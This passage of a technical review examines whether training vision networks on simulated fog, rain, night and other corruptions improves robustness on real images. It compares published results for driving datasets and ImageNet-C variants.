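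Changing the network made a bigger difference than either. RefineNet, a newer network, scored 44.3 without any fog training, while PSPNet, another leading network trained on Cityscapes, scored 24.0 in early tests. Training on the same 498 foggy images raised RefineNet's score to 46.3.

The researchers then added simulated fog to 20,000 more photographs that had no fine labels. They ran a network on the clear version of each photograph and used its predictions as labels for the foggy version. Training on both sets raised RefineNet's score by another 3.4 points, to 49.7. This gain may not come from the fog, because the 20,000 photographs also show many new streets. The researchers did not test whether training on the clear versions with the same predicted labels would also have helped.

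The share of the gap closed can't be calculated from these results, because Foggy Driving contains no clear photographs of the same places and the researchers did not train a network on real fog.

### Rain

Assion and colleagues started with DeepLabv3, a segmentation network that scored 61.4 mIoU on BDD100K's validation images and 50.7 on ACDC's rain photographs. They then trained it further on each of their simulated sets, using only the 1,820 altered images in that set. The best set, with fairly light rain streaks under an overcast sky, raised the score on real rain to 52.1. This closed 13% of the gap, although that share is hard to interpret.

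Much of the gap may have nothing to do with rain, because ACDC was recorded on different streets with a different camera. ACDC includes a clear-weather photograph of each rainy scene, but those photographs have no labels, so Assion and colleagues could not measure how much of the gap would remain in dry weather. If half of it would remain, the streaks closed about a quarter of the part caused by rain.

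The full results are less favourable than the best one. This table averages the published scores over the five intensity levels of each simulated condition:

| Simulated condition | Average mIoU on real rain | Change from 50.67 | Range over the five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | 51.76 | +1.09 | 51.41 to 52.09 |
| Wet street, with lens droplets at the top two levels | 51.14 | +0.47 | 50.67 to 51.56 |
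| Shadows and sun glare | 50.98 | +0.31 | 50.68 to 51.31 |
| Overcast sky | 50.86 | +0.19 | 50.31 to 51.22 |
| Puddles | 50.65 | −0.02 | 50.41 to 50.84 |
| Dense fog | 50.17 | −0.50 | 49.30 to 50.71 |
| Rain mixture | 49.86 | −0.81 | 48.37 to 50.76 |

Over all 35 sets, the average gain is 0.1 point, and 11 sets made the network worse, even though the scoring was generous. Each network made 30 passes through its training set, and Assion and colleagues reported the score from the pass that did best on the ACDC rain images, which were also the test images.

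No network was trained further on the unaltered photographs as a control. The closest substitute is the sun-glare sets, which simulate nearly the opposite of rain, with stronger colours, a visible sun and hard shadows. Training on them still raised the score by 0.3 points on average, so perhaps 0.3 of the 1.1 points gained from rain streaks came from the extra training and the choice of the best pass. This estimate is rough because training on varied shadows could itself help.

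The streaks worked best, which is odd because they are hard to see in many real photographs of rain, and the more complete rain mixture did worst. The overcast sky in the streak sets added only 0.2 points on its own. Thin lines across an image may discourage the network from relying on fine texture, in which case the streaks would help as generic augmentation and not because they resemble rain.

Some classes also improved more than the average. The best network's scores on walls, traffic lights, buses and motorcycles rose by more than 10% relative to its earlier scores. For a self-driving car, finding more of the motorcycles could matter more than the 1.4-point rise in the average.

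Assion and colleagues worked at neurocat, a company that tests AI systems, so they had a commercial interest in augmentation looking useful. But they published the score for every set, including those that made performance worse.

### Night and rain in a complete driving model

The largest gains on real images come from a generative model. In *FrozenDrive*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) use diffusion to turn a road layout, object positions and a text prompt into matching views from all of a car's cameras. They used the images to train SparseDrive, a driving model that detects objects, maps the road and plans a path.

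SparseDrive was trained for 100 passes through normal nuScenes scenes, then for 20 more with about 15% of the normal scenes replaced by generated night scenes. In a separate run, 26% were replaced by generated rain scenes. The test sets were 12 real night scenes and 12 real rain scenes from the same dataset, so the cameras stayed the same. DriveArena and MagicDrive-V2 are earlier generators. Detection and mapping scores are mean average precision, and the planning error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the car took.

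| Source of night or rain images | Night: detection | Night: mapping | Night: planning error | Rain: detection | Rain: mapping | Rain: planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 6.0 | 1.40 m | 31.6 | 24.8 | 0.75 m |
| Hand-made filters | 7.4 | 6.5 | 1.24 m | 30.8 | 25.2 | 0.76 m |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 7.0 | 1.09 m | 33.5 | 29.1 | 0.71 m |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 1.11 m | 33.9 | 30.0 | 0.73 m |
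| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 21.0 | 0.93 m | 35.2 | 31.4 | 0.58 m |

At night, training on FrozenDrive's images nearly tripled SparseDrive's detection score and raised its average precision in mapping pedestrian crossings from 0.07 to 6.5. The detection and mapping scores are both still low. Even with the best images, SparseDrive detects objects much less reliably at night than it did in rain without any simulated data.

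The network in the first row apparently did not get the 20 extra passes, but the networks trained with the hand-made filters did, so they serve as a partial control. They scored 0.8 points higher than the first row at night and 0.8 lower in rain. The extra passes therefore explain little of FrozenDrive's advantage, unless they offset harm from the filters.

More seriously, the generator had already learned from real night and rain. It was trained on nuScenes, whose training scenes include 2,863 night samples and 5,060 rain samples. SparseDrive never trained on these samples directly, but the generated images could still have given it information from them about how nuScenes streets look at night. A developer with thousands of labelled night images would normally train on them, and Jeong and colleagues do not report how well that works. Their experiment therefore does not show what simulation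 can achieve for a condition that developers know only from a description.

The two earlier generators had also learned from real night and rain, but they helped less. One reason could be that FrozenDrive places objects more accurately. When an existing detector ran on images generated from the layouts of nuScenes validation scenes, it scored 21.9 against the original labels with FrozenDrive and only about 15 to 16 with the other two. (On the real photographs it scored 38.0, so even the best generator lost or distorted many objects.)

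Appearance explains the difference less well. Jeong and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely the images matched written descriptions of the weather, and all three generators scored similarly. MagicDrive-V2 scored slightly higher in rain, where it helped less. Accurate labels (premise 3) may therefore have contributed more to the gains than convincing weather.

DriveArena did slightly better than FrozenDrive in rain (45.3 against 44.3) on a broader detection score, which also counts errors in an object's position, size and speed. The 12 night scenes have nearly consecutive numbers in the dataset, so they may come from only a few drives.

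Other researchers have had poor results with simple filters too. Ruck and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, report that Rothmeier and colleagues used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to create entire driving scenes in bad weather. Training on these scenes improved object detection in real bad weather, whereas simple weather overlays helped very little and sometimes did harm.

In a study covered by the same review, Gupta and colleagues trained detectors on BDD100K photographs altered by analytical filters, generative adversarial networks or style transfer, which gives one image the look of another. Style transfer did best in real adverse conditions. Ruck and colleagues also report that the physical rain simulation by Tremblay and colleagues notably improved performance on real rain. The weak results may therefore apply more to crude filters than to optical simulation in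 general. The review gives no scores for any of these studies, so the size of the effects is unclear.

### Fog, rain, snow and night together

More advanced image generation does not guarantee a large gain. Liu and colleagues compared AutoWeather4D with Cosmos-Transfer2.5 by training HRDA, a strong segmentation network, on images of adverse conditions generated by each. For AutoWeather4D, they used 6,480 frames and 20,000 training steps. They tested the networks on ACDC and on Dark Zurich, a dataset of photographs taken by day and night.

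On Dark Zurich, HRDA scored 23.92 mIoU without generated images, 23.93 with images from Cosmos-Transfer2.5, and 24.09 with images from AutoWeather4D. On ACDC, AutoWeather4D raised the score from about 49.2 to 49.8. Liu and colleagues call these gains marginal, and say they are small because HRDA is already close to the best that a network can do without data from the target conditions. This is hard to believe for Dark Zurich, where a score of 24 leaves much room for improvement.

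Mean accuracy, the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over classes, improved more than mIoU. With AutoWeather4D, it rose from 38.3 to 39.7 on Dark Zurich and from 60.7 to 62.5 on ACDC. Unlike mIoU, mean accuracy does not directly penalise the network for assigning too many pixels to a class. The networks probably labelled more pixels of some classes correctly but also applied those labels to pixels of other classes.

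The ACDC score combines fog, rain, snow and night, so a gain in one condition could hide a loss in another. A loss is most likely on snow, because the training labels did not account for what the generated snow covered.

### A control with generated test images

In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled for dataset size, which the other studies did not do. They generated snow, rain, fog, night and dusk versions of road photographs and trained CLRNet, a lane detector, on three datasets. The first had 4,000 normal photographs, including those used for validation. The second had six copies of each of these photographs. The third added 20,000 generated images to the original 4,000, which made it the same size as the second. The scores are F1, which penalizes both missed and false lanes.

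| Training data | Normal | Snow | Rain | Fog | Night | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 83.0 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 58.5 | 70.1 | 80.0 |
| The same photographs, six times | 87.3 | 51.8 | 71.5 | 58.3 | 62.7 | 75.6 |
| Normal photographs and generated conditions | 91.6 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Repetition alone raised the score by 5.7 points on snow and lowered it by 7.4 points at night. Without a repetition-only control, simulation could therefore look better or worse than it is.

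However, the same method generated the test images for every column except the first, so the 33-point gain over repetition in snow is not evidence about real snow. The detector may have learned to recognise lanes as they appear in this generator's images. Zhao and colleagues also suggest generating several versions of an image and choosing between them partly by how well lane detection works on each. If they chose the test images this way, they favoured images with visible lanes.

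The first column does use real photographs, all taken in normal conditions. There, generated weather added 4.4 points more than repetition did, so it seems to have helped as generic augmentation. In the Foggy Cityscapes study, by contrast, most networks given further training on foggy images alone did slightly worse than the original network in clear weather. Keeping clear photographs in the training data, as Zhao and colleagues did, may prevent this loss.

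### Controlled lighting

In outdoor photographs, the light changes along with the traffic, the weather and often the place, so its effect is hard to isolate. ImageNet-ES (2024) largely avoids this problem by using 202,000 photographs taken with a real camera on a test rig, with controlled changes to the lighting and camera settings. It reports that training a classifier on this real variation as well as the usual digital edits made it more robust, both on the ImageNet-ES photographs and on a standard set of simulated corruptions.

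The digital edits evidently left out something about real light and exposure that the network could learn. But they were general-purpose edits, so the result does not show how well a careful simulation of low light and sensor noise would do. In the same study, better camera settings could also raise accuracy considerably without a larger network. For a known lighting problem, it may be worth adjusting the camera before simulating anything.

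### Seasons

There is much less evidence on seasons. None of the training studies above reports a separate result for real snow, and even that would cover only part of winter, which also brings bare trees and a low sun.

Jeong and colleagues used FrozenDrive to generate snow, which was absent from their training data. On their CLIP measure, normal photographs scored 0.195 for snow, real snowy ones 0.271 and FrozenDrive's images 0.251, compared with 0.228 for DriveArena and 0.218 for MagicDrive-V2. FrozenDrive's score was therefore about three-quarters of the way from that of normal photographs to that of snowy ones. But the researchers did not train a driving model on these images and test it in real snow, and their results for rain and night suggest that this measure is a poor guide to how useful images are for training.

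Most tests on real seasonal change concern place recognition and localization, in which a system matches current camera images to stored images of the same route. The Nordland and Oxford RobotCar datasets made these tests practical. Nordland shows one Norwegian railway line in all four seasons, and Oxford RobotCar contains repeated drives along a route through Oxford over about a year.

Porav, Maddern and Newman (2018), in *Adversarial Training for Adverse Conditions*, trained a generator to change an image from one condition to another, such as night to day or winter to summer. They rewarded it for producing images whose features are easy to match to those of the stored images. They report considerably better localization across the RobotCar drives, which shows that a translated image can keep the details that identify a place. However, their system translates images during localization,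 not to augment a recogniser's training data.

Localization also tolerates more changes to an image than segmentation does, because its label is only a position, which stays correct when snow covers the kerb or a translator removes a parked car. A good localization result is therefore weak evidence that winter images would be safe for training a model that has to label kerbs and cars.

### Comparing the results

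The table leaves out tests on generated weather. Segmentation scores are mIoU and detection scores are mean average precision, so the sizes of gains are comparable only between rows with the same task and test set.

| Simulated images | Task and real test set | Before | After | Trained on unaltered images as a control? | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes, Dilation10 | Segmentation, Foggy Driving | 34.9 | 37.8 | No | Unknown |
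| Foggy Cityscapes, RefineNet | Segmentation, Foggy Driving | 44.3 | 46.3 | No | Unknown |
| The same with 20,000 more images | Segmentation, Foggy Driving | 44.3 | 49.7 | No | Unknown |
| A-BDD, best rain streaks | Segmentation, ACDC rain | 50.7 | 52.1 | No | 13% |
| A-BDD, strongest rain mixture | Segmentation, ACDC rain | 50.7 | 48.4 | No | −21% |
| AutoWeather4D | Segmentation, all of ACDC | 49.2 | 49.8 | Unclear | Unknown |
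| AutoWeather4D | Segmentation, Dark Zurich | 23.9 | 24.1 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Hand-made filters | Detection, nuScenes night | 6.6 | 7.4 | Apparently not | Unknown |
| Hand-made filters | Detection, nuScenes rain | 31.6 | 30.8 | Apparently not | Unknown |
| FrozenDrive | Detection, nuScenes night | 6.6 | 18.2 | Apparently not | Unknown |
| FrozenDrive | Detection, nuScenes rain | 31.6 | 35.2 | Apparently not | Unknown |

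Stronger simulated weather tended to give worse results when it hid the scene. In A-BDD, the score for the rain mixture fell at every step, from 50.8 at the lightest level to 48.4 at the heaviest. The score for the Albumentations rain filter fell from 51.1 to 48.1 over three settings. Scores did not decline this way for rain streaks and wet roads, which leave most objects visible. This pattern fits premise 3. It may also mean that the real test photographs contain mostly moderate weather. In that case, the heavier simulations could still be useful in a storm.

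The share of altered images in the training data could also matter. In the A-BDD study and the first Foggy Cityscapes experiment, the final stage of training used only altered images, and the gains were modest. FrozenDrive's images replaced at most about a quarter of the scenes. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the share affected the gains, and none compared several shares on real weather.

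Small gains are also hard to separate from chance. The five overcast sets in A-BDD differ only in intensity, yet their scores on real rain vary by 0.9 points without a steady trend. Random variation will differ for other networks and test sets, but a half-point gain from a single training run, such as AutoWeather4D's on ACDC, is too small to be evidence that the simulation worked.

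## Results on shifts that were not simulated

Developers who simulate fog, rain and snow for a driving model may later find that the car also has to drive through smoke. No list of weather conditions is complete, so premise 1 nearly always fails to some extent. How much this matters depends on how training on the listed conditions affects performance in unlisted ones. Researchers have found that such training can help, make no difference or do harm.

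### Two kinds of noise that look alike

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks on distorted photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Participants in a laboratory saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds. The networks, which had trained only on ordinary photographs, did worse than people on nearly all of the twelve distortions.

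The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network outperformed the human participants by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, wherever there were human results to compare. But this performance rarely carried over to other distortions. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise classified images with uniform noise at about chance level, which is 6.25% for 16 categories. Training on uniform noise didn't prepare a network any better for salt-and-pepper noise.

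Training on more distortions hardly helped with unseen ones. Two more networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. Each did well on the eight distortions in its training data but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, on which a specialist scored over 70%. Training on the other eight distortions therefore closed at most about an eighth of the gap between chance and the specialist's score.

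*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports a similar experiment with much better results. For each of 13 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues trained a network on the other 12 and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for five of them. The last column measures the gain against the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images (96.3%).

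| Corruption left out | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on the other corruptions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 | 92% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 | 85% |
| Contrast loss | 82.3 | 90.2 | 56% |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 | 10% |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 | Negative |

One likely reason for the difference is that CIFAR-10-C contains several versions of most effects. A network trained without impulse noise still trains on two other kinds of noise, and one trained without Gaussian blur still trains on other blurs. Performance on simulated fog improved very little, even though the training data included contrast loss and brightness changes. However, the gap for fog was only 6 points to begin with.

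### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

Researchers who develop robust training methods often test them on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of Common Corruptions, and leave its 15 corruptions out of the training data. That does not guarantee a test on unfamiliar conditions. As the blur experiment in the section on coverage showed, a training scheme can produce something very like a test corruption by other means. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), from corruptions chosen to be unlike the first set:

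1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, and made each in ten strengths that left the image recognisable to people.
2. They sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five strengths. An ordinary network's average error on a candidate had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. They measured how far each candidate was from ImageNet-C, using the same network features as for the minimal sample distance:

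$$d(\text{new}, \text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in \text{new}}\Big[\min_{c' \in \text{old}} \|f(c) - f(c')\|\Big]$$

4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance.

Without the limit in step 2, the procedure would probably have picked the harshest corruptions, because heavy distortion also moves an image further in feature space. The final set includes checkerboards that hide parts of the image, concentric waves, sparkles, and distortion like that of light passing through water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before they looked at how any augmentation scheme performed.

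The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is the reduction in error on the new set divided by the reduction on the old set.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |
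| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |

AutoAugment applies combinations of edits that a search program selected for their effect on ordinary accuracy. DeepAugment passes each photograph through an image-processing network whose internal values have been randomly disturbed. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of artworks, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. (The two DeepAugment networks came from other researchers, who used different training settings, so their comparison with ordinary training is less exact.)

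On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian each reduced the error by about 9 points. On the new benchmark, AugMix reduced it by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by only 1.1. The new benchmark does not seem to be harder in general, since five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation had errors between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on it than on ImageNet-C.

Breadth probably explains much of the difference between the schemes. Patch Gaussian produces a single effect, which happens to resemble the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. AugMix combines nine kinds of edit, so the images it produces vary widely, and a few may resemble a corruption that nobody planned for. Occasional close matches can be enough for a network to benefit. Visual variety alone is not sufficient, though, since Stylized-ImageNet looks extremely varied but kept only a third of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest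 that it mainly changes texture, which helps with finely patterned corruptions, and that fewer of the new corruptions are of that kind.

These averages still overstate the benefit of the augmentation schemes. Much of the gain came from one corruption that scatters dark pixels over the image. It closely resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, but the distance measure apparently did not capture the similarity. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment has an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix does a little better, at 54.3%. Gains were uneven even for the strongest scheme, DeepAugment with AugMix, which reduced the error by 31 points on one corruption and by 2.3 on another.

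### When preparing for one condition harms another

Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images makes networks less accurate on images with simulated fog. Yin and colleagues later repeated the comparison on two datasets and looked for the cause. They added Gaussian noise to every training image, varying its strength from image to image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, noise training |
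|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Simulated fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast loss | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 57.4 |

After noise training, the CIFAR-10 network's error rate in fog almost tripled, from 10% to 28%, even though both networks look more robust if one reads only the last row.

Yin and colleagues propose an explanation based on the frequencies in an image. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which are broad, gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry fine detail. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures the detail and leaves the broad pattern fairly intact. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore detail and rely on the broad pattern. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies, so they damage the pattern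 the network relies on.

Several experiments support this account. With noise at only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With noise at high frequencies, the noise-trained network did far better. The researchers also trained networks with a filter in front that removed some frequencies. On ImageNet, removing high frequencies lowered accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 40.3%, while removing some of the lowest raised it to 64.6%. On CIFAR-10, however, both filters lowered accuracy in fog.

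Frequency doesn't explain every result. In the experiment described in the section on coverage, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog made a network less accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues suspect that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of a photograph. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) adds that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and architecture. Developers therefore have to test their own network to find out in which conditions its accuracy will fall.

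Frequency may not explain all such harm. The CIFAR-10 version of Mintun and colleagues' new benchmark includes chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a poor lens leaves around objects. Patch Gaussian raised the error on these images from 42.9% to 59.5%, averaged over ten training runs, while AugMix lowered it to 19.2%.

Broad augmentation seems to avoid most of the damage. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits from AutoAugment because both are also test corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The reduced version still raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, and reached 94.6% in fog. For weather, the risk is greatest when a developer simulates one condition with one effect. For example, a developer who adds heavy noise to daylight photographs to prepare a model for night could make it worse in fog, and not notice if all the test images were taken at night.

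### The dispute over natural shifts

All of these tests used computer-made corruptions. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such corruptions predicts robustness to differences that arise without editing the images. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, was built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Models are less accurate on it than on the original test set, although no one set out to change anything.

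A model's effective robustness is its accuracy under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Among models with special training, effective robustness on simulated corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For robustness to adversarial changes, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

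Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed, based on results from two new test sets. The first was ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions described in the first section. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2% and hardly changed its error on ordinary photographs. This closed 19% of the gap between the two error rates, although neither method was designed to imitate paintings or embroidery. The second test set was the 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr, also mentioned in the first section. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix again had the lowest error.

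The two groups disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R, and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 percentage points on that dataset. They state that their results concern averages over many corruptions, and do not rule out that robustness to a specific corruption predicts robustness to a specific natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C a "systematic proxy for real-world robustness", which is too strong given the results on their other two datasets.

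### One factor at a time

Those other two datasets change one factor and hold the rest constant as far as possible, so they show which kinds of shift augmentation does not help with. For the shopfront photographs in the first section, the factor that mattered was the country. Error in France was 56.7% after ordinary training and 55.4% after training with AugMix. DeepAugment and style transfer, which did well on artistic renditions, raised it to 59.1% and 59.3%. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and changing the texture or colour of a photograph of a Mexican pharmacy does not reproduce those differences.

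The second dataset, DeepFashion Remixed, tests whether a model can identify items of clothing. Its 48,000 training images show the clothing at medium size and partly hidden. Each of the eight test sets changes one attribute. Scores are mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Training | Like the training images | Small in the image | Heavily hidden | Average of all eight shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
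| Ordinary | 77.6 | 39.4 | 41.2 | 55.1 |
| Random Erasure | 78.9 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 56.4 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 39.4 | 42.8 | 57.3 |

Random Erasure deletes rectangles from the training images to simulate objects that hide the clothing. It is the only method in the table aimed at one of these shifts, and it gained just 1.4 points on heavily hidden clothes. Style transfer, which doesn't simulate hidden clothing, gained 2.0. Premise 2 may have failed here, because a blank rectangle may be a poor imitation of an arm or a bag. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that none of the methods raised scores on shifted images much more than better performance on ordinary images would explain.

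### Similarity as an explanation

Mintun and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two groups: robustness carries over from simulated to real changes if the two affect an image in similar ways, and not otherwise. This fits most of the results. Artificial blur resembles real blur. It also fits one of Taori and colleagues' less expected findings, that adversarially trained models have effective robustness to the small differences between neighbouring video frames. Those models had learned to resist small changes to an image. (Many of them were still less accurate on the frames than ordinary models, because adversarial training costs so much accuracy overall.)

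However, Mintun and colleagues did not test the proposal on real images. Their measure compares each altered image with its original, but a photograph of a shop in France is not an altered version of one taken in Mexico. Without a separate measurement of similarity, researchers might call two shifts similar just because robustness carried over between them. The measure also covers only changes to low-level features such as colour, texture and geometry, not differences in what a scene contains.

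Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, define similarity by its effect on training, which avoids the need for paired images. Let $R_b^a$ be the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model trained on condition *a* keeps under condition *b*, with 0 standing for training on clean images only. The overlap between the two conditions is

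$$O_{a,b} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_b^a - R_b^0}{R_b^b - R_b^0} + \frac{R_a^b - R_a^0}{R_a^a - R_a^0}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose a model trained on clear images keeps 50% of its accuracy in rain, one trained on fog keeps 60%, and one trained on rain keeps 90%. Fog training then gives 10/40, or 0.25, of the benefit of rain training in rain. If rain training gives 0.35 of the benefit of fog training in fog, the overlap is 0.30.

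Laugros and colleagues computed this score for every pair of 40 artificial corruptions and used it to sort the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. In tests of 21 existing models, the average correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another was 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories.

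The categories also help to predict how models perform under natural shifts. The researchers assembled thousands of small benchmarks and correlated models' results on them with results on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. The average correlation was 0.67 with six corruptions from only two categories, 0.72 with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.75 with three from each. Correlations were lower for benchmarks in which one category had more corruptions than the others.

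These correlations look far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without correcting for how good each model is in general. They say the models' ordinary accuracies are comparable, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt, so general ability probably accounts for part of the correlation. For ImageNetV2, the older and less balanced benchmarks predicted better.

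Training on a corruption may not help with a natural shift, even if accuracy under that corruption predicts performance under the shift. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under artificial brightness changes and Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of performance on newly collected datasets such as ImageNetV2, but models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

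### Newer networks

Some of the failures above come from an older generation of networks, trained on about a million images or fewer. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews a later comparison of 52 networks with people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. Most differences in architecture and training method had little systematic effect. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human performance, and two exceeded it on average. Common architectures such as ResNet were still clearly worse than people when trained only on ImageNet. No network came close to people on heavily blurred images, a weakness hidden by the good averages.

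### From listed conditions to unlisted ones

A model's success in simulated fog and rain is some evidence that it will also do well in conditions that were not simulated but change the image similarly, such as smoke, which also hides distant objects more than near ones. The evidence is weaker for a dirty lens or a low sun, and there is hardly any for a change in what the scene contains, such as another country's road signs.

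A developer can test for this kind of transfer by leaving out one listed condition at a time, as Yin and colleagues did with corruptions. If the list is fog, rain, snow and night, the developer trains four models, each without one of the conditions, and tests each model on real images of the condition it missed. If a model does well in real snow after training on only the other three, there is more reason to expect it to handle an unlisted condition such as smoke than if it had trained on all four. The developer has to leave out close variants together, because a good score in dense fog is weak evidence about new conditions if the training data included light fog.

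However, four conditions are a very small sample. Mintun and colleagues point out that even ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions, is tiny if each corruption counts as one example. They recommend reserving some dissimilar transformations for the final test only, as researchers already do with images.

The developer should also compare each model with an ordinary one in every available condition, including those that were not simulated, and give the worst result at least as much attention as the average. For example, noise training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 5.6 points but lowered accuracy in fog by 18 points.

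## Simulation compared with real data and large-scale pretraining

A developer who leaves one condition at a time out of training and tests on it needs real images of every condition, and could also train on those images. The effort that goes into simulation could instead go into other remedies, such as labelling real images, collecting unlabelled ones or moving to a network with much broader pretraining.

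### Labelled photographs of the real condition

A few hundred labelled photographs of real fog can improve a model's performance in fog far more than simulated fog has so far. HRNet scored 32 points higher in fog after training on ACDC's 400 foggy photographs than after training on Cityscapes, while the 498 simulated images in the Foggy Cityscapes study added only two or three points on a different test set. Only part of the 32-point gain comes from training on fog, because the 400 photographs also match the ACDC test images in camera and region. The gain is still large for about 1,320 hours of labelling.

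Adding simulated images can reduce the number of photographs that need labels. Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022), in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training*, measured the saving for ordinary city driving, with no change of weather. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on mixtures of Cityscapes photographs and rendered Synscapes images, and fitted a curve to the results for each mixture:

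$$1 - \text{mAP} = 10^{a} N^{b}$$

*N* is the number of training images, mAP is mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The curves were used to calculate how many images each mixture needs to match a detector trained on 2,727 photographs.

| Share of photographs in the mixture | Photographs needed | Rendered images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,727 | 0 |
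| 50% | 1,214 | 1,213 |
| 20% | 1,137 | 4,548 |
| 10% | 778 | 7,005 |
| 5% | 908 | 17,258 |

The first 1,213 rendered images replaced 1,513 photographs, more than one photograph per rendered image. After that, reducing the number of photographs from 1,214 to 778 took nearly 5,800 more rendered images, or about 13 for each photograph replaced.

The number of real photographs that rendered images can replace also depends on the class. In the 10% mixture, matching the score took 778 photographs for people and 1,844 for cars. Cityscapes already has many cars, while the makers of Synscapes deliberately included many people, so the rendered images added the people that the photographs lacked. These figures come from one detector and 500 test images. All three researchers did the work at dSPACE, which sells simulation tools to carmakers.

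Findings differ on whether to mix simulated and real images or to train on simulated images first and real ones afterwards. Burdorf and colleagues found no significant difference over five runs of each approach. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022), which kept the total at 3,510 images, reports that even a small number of real images helps and that using them last works best.

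For fog, the learning rate used in fine-tuning can decide whether simulation helps at all. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained detectors on simulated fog, using a set of 270,000 driving images, and then fine-tuned them on real fog. At the default learning rate, the simulated images hurt performance, apparently because the detectors retained what they had learned from the artificial fog (a failure of premise 5). At ten times that rate, the detectors outperformed those trained on real fog alone, but by at most 0.0117 in mean average precision, or 1.2 points out of 100. That is a small improvement for so many images, and it counts as a gain only if the detector trained on real fog alone was tuned equally carefully.

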